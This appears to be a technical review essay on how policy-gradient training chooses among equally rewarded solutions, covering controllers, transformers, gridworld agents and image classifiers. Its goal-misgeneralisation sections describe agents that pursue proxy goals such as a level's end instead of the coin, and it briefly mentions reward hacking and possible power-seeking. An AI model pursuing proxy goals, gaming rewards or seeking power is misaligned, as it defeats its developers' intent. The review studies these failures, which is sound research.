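Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. The system has a state $x$, a list of $D$ numbers such as positions and speeds. At each step the controller chooses a control $u$, and the next state is

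$$x' = Ax + Bu .$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the system moves without control, and $B$ describes how the controls affect it. A linear controller sets $u = Kx$, so the next state is $x' = (A + BK)x$, and training adjusts the entries of $K$. The cost is the squared length of the state, summed over $H$ steps. The usual problem also penalises control effort. Razin and colleagues drop that penalty and let the controls push the state in any direction, so the best controller cancels the system's own motion and brings the state to zero in one step.

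A controller is perfect from a training start $x_0$ if $(A + BK)x_0 = 0$. This condition determines how $K$ acts on $x_0$ and its multiples, but not in other directions. If the training starts don't span the whole space, infinitely many controllers share the lowest possible training cost, and some of them do very badly from other starts. Similarly, a classifier with many more weights than examples can fit its training data equally well in many ways, some of which do very badly on new examples.

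Training starts from $K = 0$ and follows the exact gradient of the cost. Razin and colleagues prove that each update involves only the states that the system passes through from the initial states used in training. $K$ therefore stays at zero throughout training in any direction orthogonal to every state visited.

### One start, two systems

Take two dimensions, eight steps, $B$ equal to the identity matrix, and a single training start at $(1, 0)$.

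In the first system, $A$ is also the identity, so without control the state stays where it is. Every state that training visits is a multiple of $(1, 0)$. The controller learns to bring these states to zero but nothing about the second coordinate. If we start the system at $(0, 1)$, the controller does nothing and the state stays there for all eight steps, at an avoidable cost of 8.

The other system swaps the two coordinates at every step. With $K = 0$, the state goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ and back, so the first trajectory visits both directions. A correction matters more when more steps remain. The state is at $(1, 0)$ with 8, 6, 4 and 2 steps left, which add up to 20, and at $(0, 1)$ with 7, 5, 3 and 1 left, which add up to 16. Because the cost is quadratic, the gradient components have twice these magnitudes, 40 and 32. The proof uses a step size of 1/40, so one update cancels all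 of the motion from $(1, 0)$ and 80 per cent of the motion from $(0, 1)$.

Training then stops, because the controller is already perfect from its only training start. From the unseen start $(0, 1)$, the state moves to $(0.2, 0)$ and then to zero, at an avoidable cost of 0.04. A controller that is perfect from $(1, 0)$ but does nothing at $(0, 1)$ would have an avoidable cost of 1. In $D$ dimensions, Razin and colleagues prove that the ratio between these two costs is at most

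$$\frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2} ,$$

so generalisation becomes perfect as the horizon $H$ grows.

The controller learned about $(0, 1)$ only because its untrained version let the state go there, which makes the result sensitive to the step size. With very small steps, the controller improves gradually at $(1, 0)$, so less and less of the state reaches $(0, 1)$ and the controller learns less about it. Numerically integrating the same example gives an avoidable cost of about 0.43 instead of 0.04.

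### Neither the smallest controller nor a typical one

For linear models, the usual proxy for simplicity is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Supervised gradient descent on a linear model, starting from zero, finds the solution with the smallest norm. If we trained $K$ this way to give the right control at $(1, 0)$, its control at $(0, 1)$ would be zero in either system. In the swap system, that controller has a squared norm of 1, while the one policy gradient finds has a squared norm of 1.64. So policy gradient does not find the smallest-norm controller, and here it generalises better as a result.

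Razin and colleagues leave open whether policy gradient minimises some other measure of complexity. The example suggests that it doesn't minimise any measure that depends only on the controller. Lengthening the horizon from 8 steps to 18 doesn't change which controllers are perfect from $(1, 0)$, but it raises the share of the motion that policy gradient cancels at $(0, 1)$ from 80 to 90 per cent. A fixed measure could explain both outcomes only if its value were exactly the same for the two resulting controllers.

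Random sampling wouldn't reproduce this generalisation either. Suppose we draw the entries of $K$ independently from a normal distribution centred on zero and keep the draws that are perfect from $(1, 0)$. That condition doesn't involve the entries that act on $(0, 1)$, so they stay random. On average, such a controller does worse from $(0, 1)$ than one that does nothing there.

Policy gradient and random sampling clearly differ here. But the Oxford group's argument depends mainly on some functions taking up more of weight space than others, and in this model none does, because every $K$ computes a different controller. As with the bandits, only the starting weights and the training method can determine which perfect solution is reached.

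These results are also limited by their use of exact gradients, computed by differentiating through a known model of the system with a deterministic controller. REINFORCE instead has to try random actions. In the identity system, even slightly random controls would push the state off its line, so the learner would also encounter the second direction. With steady noise, only one controller has the lowest average cost, so implicit bias can't affect which optimal controller is learned.

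Most systems help generalisation more than the identity does and less than the swap does. Razin and colleagues prove that when $A$ has random entries, the first update improves performance from unseen starts on average. With five dimensions and five steps, the guaranteed improvement is at most about one part in 65 billion. In their experiments at that size, with 20 random seeds, generalisation was substantial though imperfect in random systems and absent in the identity system.

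### Pendulums and quadcopters

Razin and colleagues also trained small ReLU networks, four layers deep and 50 units wide, to control two simulated non-linear systems. In one, the network has to balance a pendulum upright, at an angle of 3.14 radians. Training used two starts, half a radian to either side of upright. For comparison, they trained another network to balance the pendulum from the same two starts but let it hang when it started from the others. The table gives the angle after 100 steps from starts not used in the ordinary training (0 and 6.28 both mean hanging straight down).

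| Starting angle | Policy gradient | Deliberately spoiled network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 3.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.79 | 3.10 | 0.01 |
| 1.57 | 3.11 | 0.02 |
| 4.71 | 3.17 | 6.27 |
| 5.50 | 3.18 | 6.28 |

The spoiled network shows that some weights succeed in training and fail elsewhere, but ordinary training did not produce them. This fits the linear theory, because an untrained network applies almost no torque and the pendulum therefore falls through the lower angles early in training.

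The quadcopter results are more mixed. The task was to bring the craft to a height of 1 and hold it there, and training used seven starts at heights between 0.75 and 1.25. From five unseen starts at height 0.5, the craft finished at heights of 1.00, 1.02, 1.04, 0.88 and 0.50, and in the last case it was tilted and falling fast. Generalisation got worse as the starts moved further from those in training.

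Another quadcopter test is harder to explain by exploration. The network was trained from starting positions up to 0.5 units to the side of the target. It then steered the quadcopter close to the target position from as far as 1.25 units away, though the quadcopter was often still moving quickly at the end. A falling quadcopter doesn't drift sideways, so early failures during training would not have taken it that far to the side. Razin and colleagues conclude that non-linear systems need a better measure of exploration. Alternatively, the network's bias towards smooth functions may have extended what it had learned to new positions. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing the trained network with random networks that succeed from the training starts would help.

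### Following a chain for a reward at the end

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied transformers, the architecture behind language models, in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. The transformer receives the links of two separate chains of $n$ points each, in jumbled order, and a starting point on one of the chains. It writes down one point after another until it writes the last point of either chain. It earns a reward of 1 if that point is the end of the chain it started on and 0 otherwise, regardless of which points it wrote along the way.

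The efficient solution is to step forward along the chain. But a transformer can also earn nearly full reward by stepping backward most of the time, as long as it almost never jumps to the other chain. Suppose it steps forward with probability 0.1 and backward with probability 0.9, except at the first point, where it can only go forward. On a chain of ten points, it takes about 109 million steps on average to get from the first point to the last, compared with nine for the efficient solution.

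Ran-Milo and colleagues prove which of these solutions policy gradient finds in a simplified one-layer transformer. If a share $c$ of the training examples start within some fixed distance of the end, then after training time of order $n^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$ the model steps forward with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ from any point on the chain. The proof also requires all the other examples to start far from the end, but Ran-Milo and colleagues think this condition is an artefact of their proof method. If instead every training example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

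A rough calculation shows why the easy examples matter so much. Let the model step forward with probability $f$ and otherwise jump to a random place, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. From $k$ steps away, it succeeds with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 f^k ,$$

and a small increase in $f$ raises this at the rate $\tfrac12 k f^{k-1}$. With $f = 0.6$, the rate is 0.6 from two steps away, 0.0006 from twenty, and about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ from fifty. Far from the end, almost every attempt includes a jump, so the reward is close to a coin flip and says almost nothing about whether a step forward was a good idea.

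The model starts out treating all points alike, and the training data preserve that symmetry, so its behaviour depends only on its probabilities of stepping forward, stepping backward and jumping. Because it can't learn one rule for short chains and another for long ones, what it learns close to the end of a chain works everywhere. Much of the generalisation from easy to hard examples therefore comes from the architecture.

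### Efficient is not the same as simple

Ran-Milo and colleagues call the result an implicit bias towards efficient reasoning. Efficient here means taking few steps, which differs from having a short description. The rules "go forward" and "usually go backward" are about equally short, but the backward rule produces a longer walk.

Part of the preference comes from the reward. The model always has some probability of jumping, and a longer walk gives it more chances to jump. From the first of ten points, the forward walker can earn 99 per cent of the reward while jumping as often as about once in 450 steps, whereas the backward walker can jump only about once in five billion. The backward solution therefore needs far more extreme weights.

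For the same reason, if we drew the model's few effective weights at random and kept the draws with nearly full reward, most would probably be forward walkers. This should hold even if we judged the draws only on hard examples, since random sampling doesn't need a gradient. Policy gradient doesn't reach a good policy when trained only on those examples. Adding easy examples determines whether it finds one, but barely changes which policies count as good.

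The theorem also assumes that the model begins with a slight preference for forward over backward steps. This assumption is meant to stand in for pretraining, but it means that the model already favours the behaviour that wins out in training. The theorem doesn't cover a model that starts out preferring backward steps.

Müller and Cayci, whose theorem identifies where exact natural policy gradient ends, also show how the start matters along the way. After training time $t$, the policy $\pi$ is the one that maximises

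$$R(\pi) - \frac{1}{t} \sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\, \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid s)\big) ,$$

where $R$ is the expected reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy and $d^\pi(s)$ the share of time that $\pi$ spends in state $s$. Training for a while is then equivalent to maximising reward with a penalty for departing from the start, and the penalty weakens over time. Departures in states that the new policy rarely visits cost almost nothing. This favours simple policies only if the starting policy was simple. Hu and colleagues use the high-entropy bias of their actor-critic method to prove that it keeps moving through the whole environment.

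### From one layer to language models

Ran-Milo and colleagues proved their results for a transformer without the usual non-linear attention, with most of its weights fixed and training on exact gradients. They relaxed these assumptions in experiments that trained all the weights of a one-layer model with REINFORCE, starting from tiny random values. On chains of 12 points, the model got 99.3 per cent of test examples right and used the forward walk on 94.2 per cent. When they trained it only on starts within four steps of the end, it solved every test example by walking forward, including those that needed 11 steps. But they limited its output to $n + 1$ tokens, so a long backward walk could not have reached the end within the limit. These runs are therefore better evidence for the generalisation than for a preference for efficiency.

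They then used GRPO to train two open language models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each problem was a shuffled list of equations for 15 binary variables, and the model had to find the value of one variable. The reward depended on the final answer and its format. A problem's difficulty level was the length of the longest chain of dependencies leading to the answer. The table gives accuracy on the hardest problems, level 15.

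| Levels in training | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Training only on the hardest problems taught the models almost nothing about solving them, since their accuracy stayed close to the 50 per cent that guessing gives. Training that never included those problems worked well. Variety alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen trained on three levels in both of the following cases. It reached 96.8 per cent after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, but only 52.9 per cent after training on levels 13, 14 and 15.

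Training language models only on very easy problems did not carry over to the hardest ones, although the theorem would allow such generalisation. Unlike the one-layer model, a large model can learn a rule that works only on short problems.

Ran-Milo and colleagues gave Qwen problems with a single chain of dependencies and had another language model classify the method used in 100 of its correct solutions. In 98 of them, Qwen traced the chain back from the target and then computed forward. Qwen had learned to write out reasoning before policy-gradient training began, so this figure can't show how much that training contributed to its use of this method.

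### The same network under supervised training

A later theorem compares the two kinds of training directly. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, gave a one-layer transformer a starting state and a list of $L$ operations to apply in order. The network can already carry out any single operation, but it has to learn to attend to the next one in the list.

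With a reward only for the correct final state, REINFORCE learns the task when the list length $L$ is below a certain constant. Beyond about twice that constant, the network starts at chance level and the gradient is exponentially small in $L$, because nearly all its successes are lucky guesses. Supervised training from the same starting weights learns much longer lists. Where both methods succeed, the trained network puts nearly all its attention on the correct operation. However, supervised training has more information, since it uses the correct state after every operation, while REINFORCE uses only whether the final state was right.

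Huang and colleagues also prove what happens when training mixes lists of different lengths. If each length is a moderate multiple of the one before, partial progress on one length makes the next learnable, and learning moves steadily from short to long. If the gaps are large, performance stalls for a long time after each length and then improves suddenly. They saw both patterns when they trained models on multiplication with different mixtures of digit lengths.

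*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves a similar theorem for a curriculum set by hand, showing that increasing the reasoning depth in stages reduces the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial. Its analysis takes only one gradient step per stage, so it shows that there is a signal to learn from but doesn't cover how a policy's early preferences can reinforce themselves over many updates.

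## A gridworld agent: simple policies first, better ones later

Long plateaus that end in sudden improvement, like those Huang and colleagues saw in multiplication, also appear when an agent learns to cross a small grid. Elliott and colleagues trained such an agent with REINFORCE and explain its plateaus with a Bayesian theory, in which a simple but mediocre policy takes up so much weight space that a better, more complicated one outweighs it only after a lot of experience. This is the closest anyone has come to applying the Oxford group's account to reinforcement learning. The agent did learn simple policies first, but other details of its training fit the theory less well.

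### A posterior over policies

The theory gives each trajectory $\tau$ a regret $g(\tau)$, the gap between the best expected return from its starting position and the return it actually got. Suppose we have $n$ recorded trajectories, and a policy with weights $w_i$ produced trajectory $\tau_i$. The estimated regret of a candidate policy with weights $w$ is

$$G_n(w) = \frac{\rho_1(w)\,g(\tau_1) + \dots + \rho_n(w)\,g(\tau_n)}{n} ,$$

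where $\rho_i(w)$ is the candidate's probability of producing $\tau_i$ divided by the probability under the policy that did produce it. This ratio is the reweighting that lets one policy's data count as evidence about another. If the old policy gave every action in a ten-step trajectory a probability of 0.5 and the candidate gives each 0.9, the trajectory counts $1.8^{10} \approx 357$ times. A few trajectories can therefore dominate the estimate when the candidate is very different from the policies that gathered the data.

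With a prior $\phi(w)$ over the weights, the generalised posterior is

$$p(w \mid D_n) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-nG_n(w)}\,\phi(w) ,$$

where $D_n$ is the data and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The supervised posterior discards every network that makes a mistake on the training set. This one keeps all of them, but makes those with high regret less probable. After 1,000 trajectories, an extra 0.01 of regret divides a policy's probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

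The exponential is a convention from control theory, which treats a cost as the negative logarithm of a probability. The usual loss in supervised learning is already a negative log probability, which fixes its scale, but rewards have no natural scale. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the task unchanged, but has the same effect on the posterior as raising every likelihood to the tenth power. It would make almost no difference to the training runs, because they used Adam, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. So the theory can't give an exact number of trajectories without a rule for setting the reward scale.

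### When a better policy overtakes a simpler one

The theory measures simplicity with the local learning coefficient (LLC), written $\lambda$. The weights near a solution whose regret is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than the solution's occupy a volume that shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. If there is one weight and the regret near the solution is $w^2$, this volume is a range of width proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the regret is $w^4$, it is flatter near the solution and $\lambda = 1/4$. A weight that doesn't affect the regret adds nothing to $\lambda$.

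Halving $\varepsilon$ divides the volume by about 360 million when the LLC is 28.42, and by about $10^{38}$ when it is 126.17. A low LLC means many nearby weight settings do almost as well. This is related to the idea that simple functions fill more of weight space, but the LLC describes the area around one solution and doesn't measure how long a description of the policy must be.

Elliott and colleagues' main theorem is about how much posterior probability collects in a small region $U$ around a solution $w_0$. The free energy $F_n(U)$ is the negative logarithm of that probability, before dividing by $Z$, and satisfies

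$$F_n(U) = n\,G_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n + \text{smaller terms} .$$

A region with lower free energy has more probability. The first term is the solution's total regret over all the data, and the second is a penalty for occupying little volume. The regret term grows in proportion to $n$, but the volume penalty grows only with $\log n$. With little data, a policy with higher regret can be more probable if it occupies more volume, but with enough data the policy with lower regret is always more probable.

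Setting the free energies of two solutions equal gives the number of trajectories $n^*$ at which the better one overtakes the simpler one:

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\text{LLC gap}}{\text{regret gap}} .$$

The two LLCs above, which are averages from the experiment, differ by 97.75. If the more complicated policy has 0.05 less regret, the right-hand side is $97.75/0.05 = 1{,}955$, which gives $n^* \approx 19{,}300$. After 1,000 trajectories, the simple policy's extra regret raises its free energy by 50, but its larger volume lowers it by 675. After 100,000 trajectories, the extra regret raises it by 5,000 and the larger volume lowers it by only 1,125.

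The change is abrupt because free energy is on a logarithmic scale, so a small difference in it corresponds to a large ratio of probabilities. At 20,000 trajectories, less than 4 per cent past the switching point, the better policy's region is more than ten trillion times as probable as the simpler one's. Doubling all the rewards would move the switching point to about 8,900.

### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

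The agent, a mouse, moves up, down, left or right on an open 11-by-11 grid until it reaches the cheese or runs out of time. Reaching the cheese in $T$ steps gives a reward of $\gamma^{T-1}$, so shorter routes give a higher reward. In a share $1-\alpha$ of episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it is equally likely to be in any cell. There are only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, few enough to calculate the exact regret of any policy.

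They trained a convolutional network from random weights, using REINFORCE without a baseline, and took a fresh batch of trajectories from the current policy for every update. Most runs with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.98$ stayed on three plateaus in turn:

- **Coin-flip policy (phase 1).** The mouse goes up or left with equal probability, wherever it and the cheese are.
- **Corner policy (phase 2b).** The mouse takes a shortest path to the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if it lies on such a path.
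- **Cheese policy (phase 3).** The mouse takes a shortest path to the cheese.

A simpler version of the corner policy, phase 2a, ignores the cheese completely. The researchers classified a network as being in a phase when the distance between its action probabilities and those of the phase's ideal policy was below 15 per cent of the maximum.

LLCs were estimated for 25 runs that differed only in their random seed, and 23 of them went through all three phases. The table gives the average LLC and its standard deviation for each phase. It also gives the regret of an agent that follows each phase's policy exactly, which can be calculated from the rules of the game.

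| Policy | Average LLC | Standard deviation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip | 28.42 | 5.65 | 0.51 |
| Corner | 126.17 | 47.04 | 0.37 |
| Cheese | 328.69 | 85.21 | 0 |

At each transition the regret dropped sharply and the LLC rose sharply, a pattern Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". The overall size of the weights grew steadily from about 70 to 77, so a complexity measure based only on weight size would not have revealed the transitions.

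The corner policy didn't always appear. Elliott and colleagues tried twelve combinations of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, with 14 or 15 seeds each. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha$ at 0.6 or 0.7, every run went straight from the coin-flip policy to the cheese policy, and with $\gamma = 0.98$ and $\alpha = 0.7$, some runs did too.

In all 25 runs, the LLC also fell gradually during the cheese phase, although the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as SGD converging to simpler representations of the same solution. This part of the experiment is closest to the supervised question, because regret was no longer driving the change. But the LLC estimate could also fall without the network becoming simpler in any other sense. The estimate depends on how much worse a policy performs when noise disturbs its weights, and as training makes the right moves more certain, the same amount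 of noise changes fewer of them.

### Comparing the formula with the runs

The theory correctly predicts that policies with low LLCs come first, but its formula for when the switch happens is less accurate. Given the true regret gap of about 0.14 between the coin-flip and corner policies, the formula predicts a switch after about 6,100 trajectories, fewer than the 9,600 or more used in a single update. The researchers' fit to the training times puts the actual transition near update 990, after more than nine million trajectories. They claim to make only qualitative predictions, and the arbitrary scale of rewards could explain a mismatch in the raw count.

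Changing the scale can't explain why the switch moves in the opposite direction from the prediction as $\alpha$ rises. Raising $\alpha$ puts the cheese away from the corner more often, which widens the regret gap between the coin-flip and corner policies. If the LLCs stay the same, the switch should come earlier, but in the fit it comes about 200 updates later as $\alpha$ goes from 0.4 to 0.7.

The formula also fails to predict the corner phase. The LLC rises by about 700 per unit of regret removed between the coin-flip policy and the corner policy, but by only about 540 between the corner policy and the cheese policy. At those rates, the corner policy never has the lowest free energy, so the posterior should jump directly from the coin-flip policy to the cheese policy at around 5,000 trajectories. Rescaling the rewards would move that jump but not bring back the corner phase. To show that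 the LLC wasn't just a linear function of regret, Elliott and colleagues compared the two rates across the 23 runs and found a clear difference.

Some of this could be due to how the LLCs are estimated. The researchers repeatedly add small random changes to the trained weights while pulling them towards lower regret and back towards their starting point, then multiply the average rise in regret by 1,000. An LLC of 329 therefore means that regret rose by 0.33 on average, which is more than a third of the best possible return. The theory is about tiny neighbourhoods of the trained weights, and a rise that large suggests the estimate covers a wider area. Because regret can't rise above 0.86 in this game, the method may also understate the cheese policy's LLC. If that LLC were about 390, the corner policy would be favoured at some stage.

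Otherwise, the corner phase probably comes from how gradient training moves through weight space. A posterior can shift its probability to any region of that space, but REINFORCE has to get there in small steps, using rewards that its current policy can reach. A mouse that already drifts up and left is close to the corner policy, and it rarely finds cheese below it or to its right. It may learn the corner policy first because that policy is nearby, regardless of how much volume the policy occupies in weight space.

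### What the theorem assumes

The theorem takes the policies that gather the data as given and treats the trajectories as independent. In real training, each new policy depends on earlier trajectories, and this dependence trapped about a quarter of the natural-policy-gradient runs in the two-action bandit. In the theorem, enough data always favours the policy with lower regret, because the policies gathering the data don't respond to what the learner has already seen. The proof also assumes that these policies settle on one that isn't optimal, whereas successful training approaches an optimal one.

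Another condition is that no trajectory can do better than the best expected return from its starting position. This holds if every action has a deterministic outcome, as in the gridworld, but it can fail when outcomes are random. If the best available action gives a return of 0 or 2 with equal probability, its expected return is 1, and a trajectory that gets 2 has a regret of −1. Elliott and colleagues say that going much beyond deterministic environments will need new techniques.

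The network also doesn't meet all of the theorem's mathematical assumptions. The theorem requires smooth activation functions, but the network uses ReLUs. It also requires bounded weights and assumes that some setting of them gives an exactly optimal policy, but a softmax with bounded weights gives every wrong move at least a small probability. These gaps may matter little in practice. A more serious question is whether the first two phases are local minima of the regret, as the comparison of free energies requires. Gradient training left both phases by small steps, which suggests that a path of decreasing regret may have led out of each.

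The experiment follows the stages within each run, so it doesn't show how the posterior relates to the endpoints of SGD, a question Elliott and colleagues leave open. The gridworld has many optimal policies because there are usually several shortest paths to the cheese. One could test the relationship by counting how often the trained networks take each path and comparing those frequencies with the ones among random networks with equally low regret.

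One comparison did involve policies with equal regret. The corner and cheese policies are both optimal in episodes where the cheese is in the corner. LLC estimates that used only these episodes often still jumped when a network changed from one policy to the other, even though its behaviour in those episodes stayed optimal. But the estimates varied too much, within and between runs, to show which policy is simpler.

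### Two goals that earn the same reward

If the cheese is always in the corner during training, a mouse that wants cheese gets the same reward as one that wants to reach the corner. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents learn in cases like this. They adopted Rohin Shah's term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

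Their best-known case is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents mostly ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The agents still collected the coin slightly more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident.

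Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The agents could have treated those levels as exceptions and kept ignoring coins elsewhere, but they mostly learned to go for the coin. This resembles the supervised result that networks find a general rule when a huge number of patchwork functions would also fit the training data. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could also find them in the rest of the level.

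Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent learns a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it relies on simpler features or because it gives more frequent feedback. They cite Valle Pérez and colleagues' work on simplicity bias for the first explanation, but the second doesn't require such a bias. In another of their games, only opening chests earns a reward, and each chest uses up a key. Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys still collected every key when keys were plentiful, although half of the keys were useless. Collecting keys isn't obviously a simpler goal than opening chests, but an agent has to do it first and gets more practice at it.

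CoinRun also shows that training can produce more than one proxy in the same network. PPO's critic, which predicts returns, gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running right, away from those positions, all 114 times it got there.

The share of training levels that must distinguish the two goals depends on the game. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a mouse in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. The open grid is a simplified version of this environment. The mouse learned to head for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10 per cent of training levels. In a variant where the cheese usually lay on a dish, the mouse learned to seek the cheese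 when the two were apart in about 1 per cent of levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that such failures are possible when training only approximately maximises the average return and the levels that separate the two goals are rare enough. If the highest return is 1 and only 1 per cent of levels separate the goals, pursuing the wrong goal everywhere lowers the average return by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best return can't rule it out. The theorem doesn't predict which goal the agent will learn, and they state that they don't model inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others. The free-energy formula predicts that the simpler policy will stay favoured for longer when distinguishing levels are rare, because the regret gap is then small. Elliott and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation as arguably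 an example of this, and speculate that power-seeking could be another.

If so, longer training should eventually correct the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training for substantially longer helped only slightly in the dish game. Changing which levels the agent trained on helped much more. They used methods that estimate the agent's regret on each level and keep returning to those where it is highest. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods show it more and more such levels. The data's dependence on the learner therefore worked against the wrong goal. In the corner game, all the methods produced the intended behaviour when only 1 per cent of the original levels distinguished the goals. The most advanced method, which was also given the best possible return on every level, did so in all three games with as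 few as one distinguishing level in 100,000.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) comes closest to counting the endpoints that training reaches. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek shrank the mazes, which cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes, and trained over 1,000 agents.

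Among 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, most again preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose a green line over the gem. This seems to be because the network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that had learned to look for its target in the green channel would choose a green line over the gem, and one that used the red channel would choose the gem. On plain black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly between red and green lines. How strongly an agent preferred green to red accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line.

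Random sampling should give an even split if looking for red and looking for green are equally simple. But so should any training method that treats the two channels alike, so the split can't show that policy gradient resembles random sampling. Rare outcomes would be more informative. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If half of the random networks that solve the maze had the same preference, that would be strong evidence that policy gradient differs from random sampling, but nobody has sampled those networks. The seed also changed the training levels in these experiments, so some of the variation may come from the levels rather than the starting weights.

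### Entropy bonuses and flat optima

Developers often add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the choice of actions random. The agents in CoinRun were trained with one. The bonus encourages exploration and may also affect which of several good policies training finds.

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on two chaotic systems from physics. They trained ten PPO agents at each of five bonus levels, including zero. The bonus shrank steadily to zero over the first quarter of training, so every agent had the same objective for the rest. Any lasting difference between the groups must have come from the path that training took.

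The early bonuses left lasting differences in the networks' complexity and robustness to noise. The complexity measure multiplies together the weight norms of the network's layers, which limits how sharply its output can change with its input. In the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection, agents with larger early bonuses ended up with less complex networks and lost less performance when noise disturbed their observations. In the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky system, which describes phenomena such as unstable flames, moderate bonuses had the same effect, but the largest one increased both complexity and the performance lost to noise. A measure of how sensitive the action probabilities are to the weights followed a broadly similar pattern.

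So the simplicity of PPO's policies, by this measure, depends on the size of the bonus, which developers choose for other reasons. A larger bonus doesn't always mean a simpler policy, since the effect reverses in one system. Ten agents per setting are also too few to show how the distribution of final policies changes.

Sensitivity to the weights connects these results to the older idea of flat optima, which are solutions whose performance barely changes when the weights change slightly. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, link flatness to a policy's robustness. Changing a network's weights changes its actions, so if no weight change up to a certain size lowers the return much, the resulting changes in action don't either. In simulations, flatter policies were also more robust to changes in the rewards and the environment.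 *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts the argument to fine-tuning language models.

A flat optimum fills more of the weight space around it than a sharp one, so random sampling would tend to find it more often. But evidence that flat policies are robust doesn't show that policy gradient finds them unaided. Flatness can also be a misleading measure of simplicity. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes none of the agent's actions. The policy is as simple as before, but disturbing either layer's weights by a given amount now affects its return differently.

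## Networks trained on changing data

In the experiments on chaotic systems, the early entropy bonuses still affected the networks at the end of training. Random sampling has no such memory. Let $S_1$ be the data from early in training and $S_2$ the data that come later. Bayes' rule gives

$$P_B(f \mid S_1, S_2) \propto P(S_2 \mid f)\,P(S_1 \mid f)\,P(f) ,$$

which is the same whichever set comes first. If $S_2$ replaces $S_1$ instead of adding to it, the posterior is just $P_B(f \mid S_2)$, with no trace of the earlier data.

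Changing the data during training can affect which function SGD finds, even in the toy network with two weights, which outputs 1 when $wx + b > 0$. With one training example (input 0, correct output 0), SGD from random weights ended at "always 0" in 5/8 of runs. Suppose instead that the label is wrong at first and is corrected later. Training first pushes $b$ above zero in the runs where it started below, then lowers it until it is just below zero in every run. The sign of $w$ then determines the function, so the share of runs ending at "always 0", the simpler function, falls from 5/8 to 1/2, and the other half end at "copy". Every run still fits the final data, which are the same as before.

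### Same final data, different classifiers

*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested for this kind of memory in image classifiers. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 passes through the data. The runs differed only in the first 1,000 passes, and all of them used the full, correctly labelled training set for the last 1,500. Some runs started with a small part of the training set, which then grew. Others started with wrong labels that were gradually corrected. In a third group, the remaining wrong labels also changed at random on every pass. The table gives the errors at the end of training.

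| First 1,000 passes | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full, correct data | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels that keep changing | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, gradually corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Growing training set | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All four groups fit the final data almost equally well, but starting with a small training set raised the test error by more than half. Test accuracy had levelled off, so more training on the final data was not closing the gap. If SGD sampled from the networks that fit the final data, the test errors would have been about the same. The data changed on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the network did, so changing the data was enough to make the results differ from those expected under such sampling.

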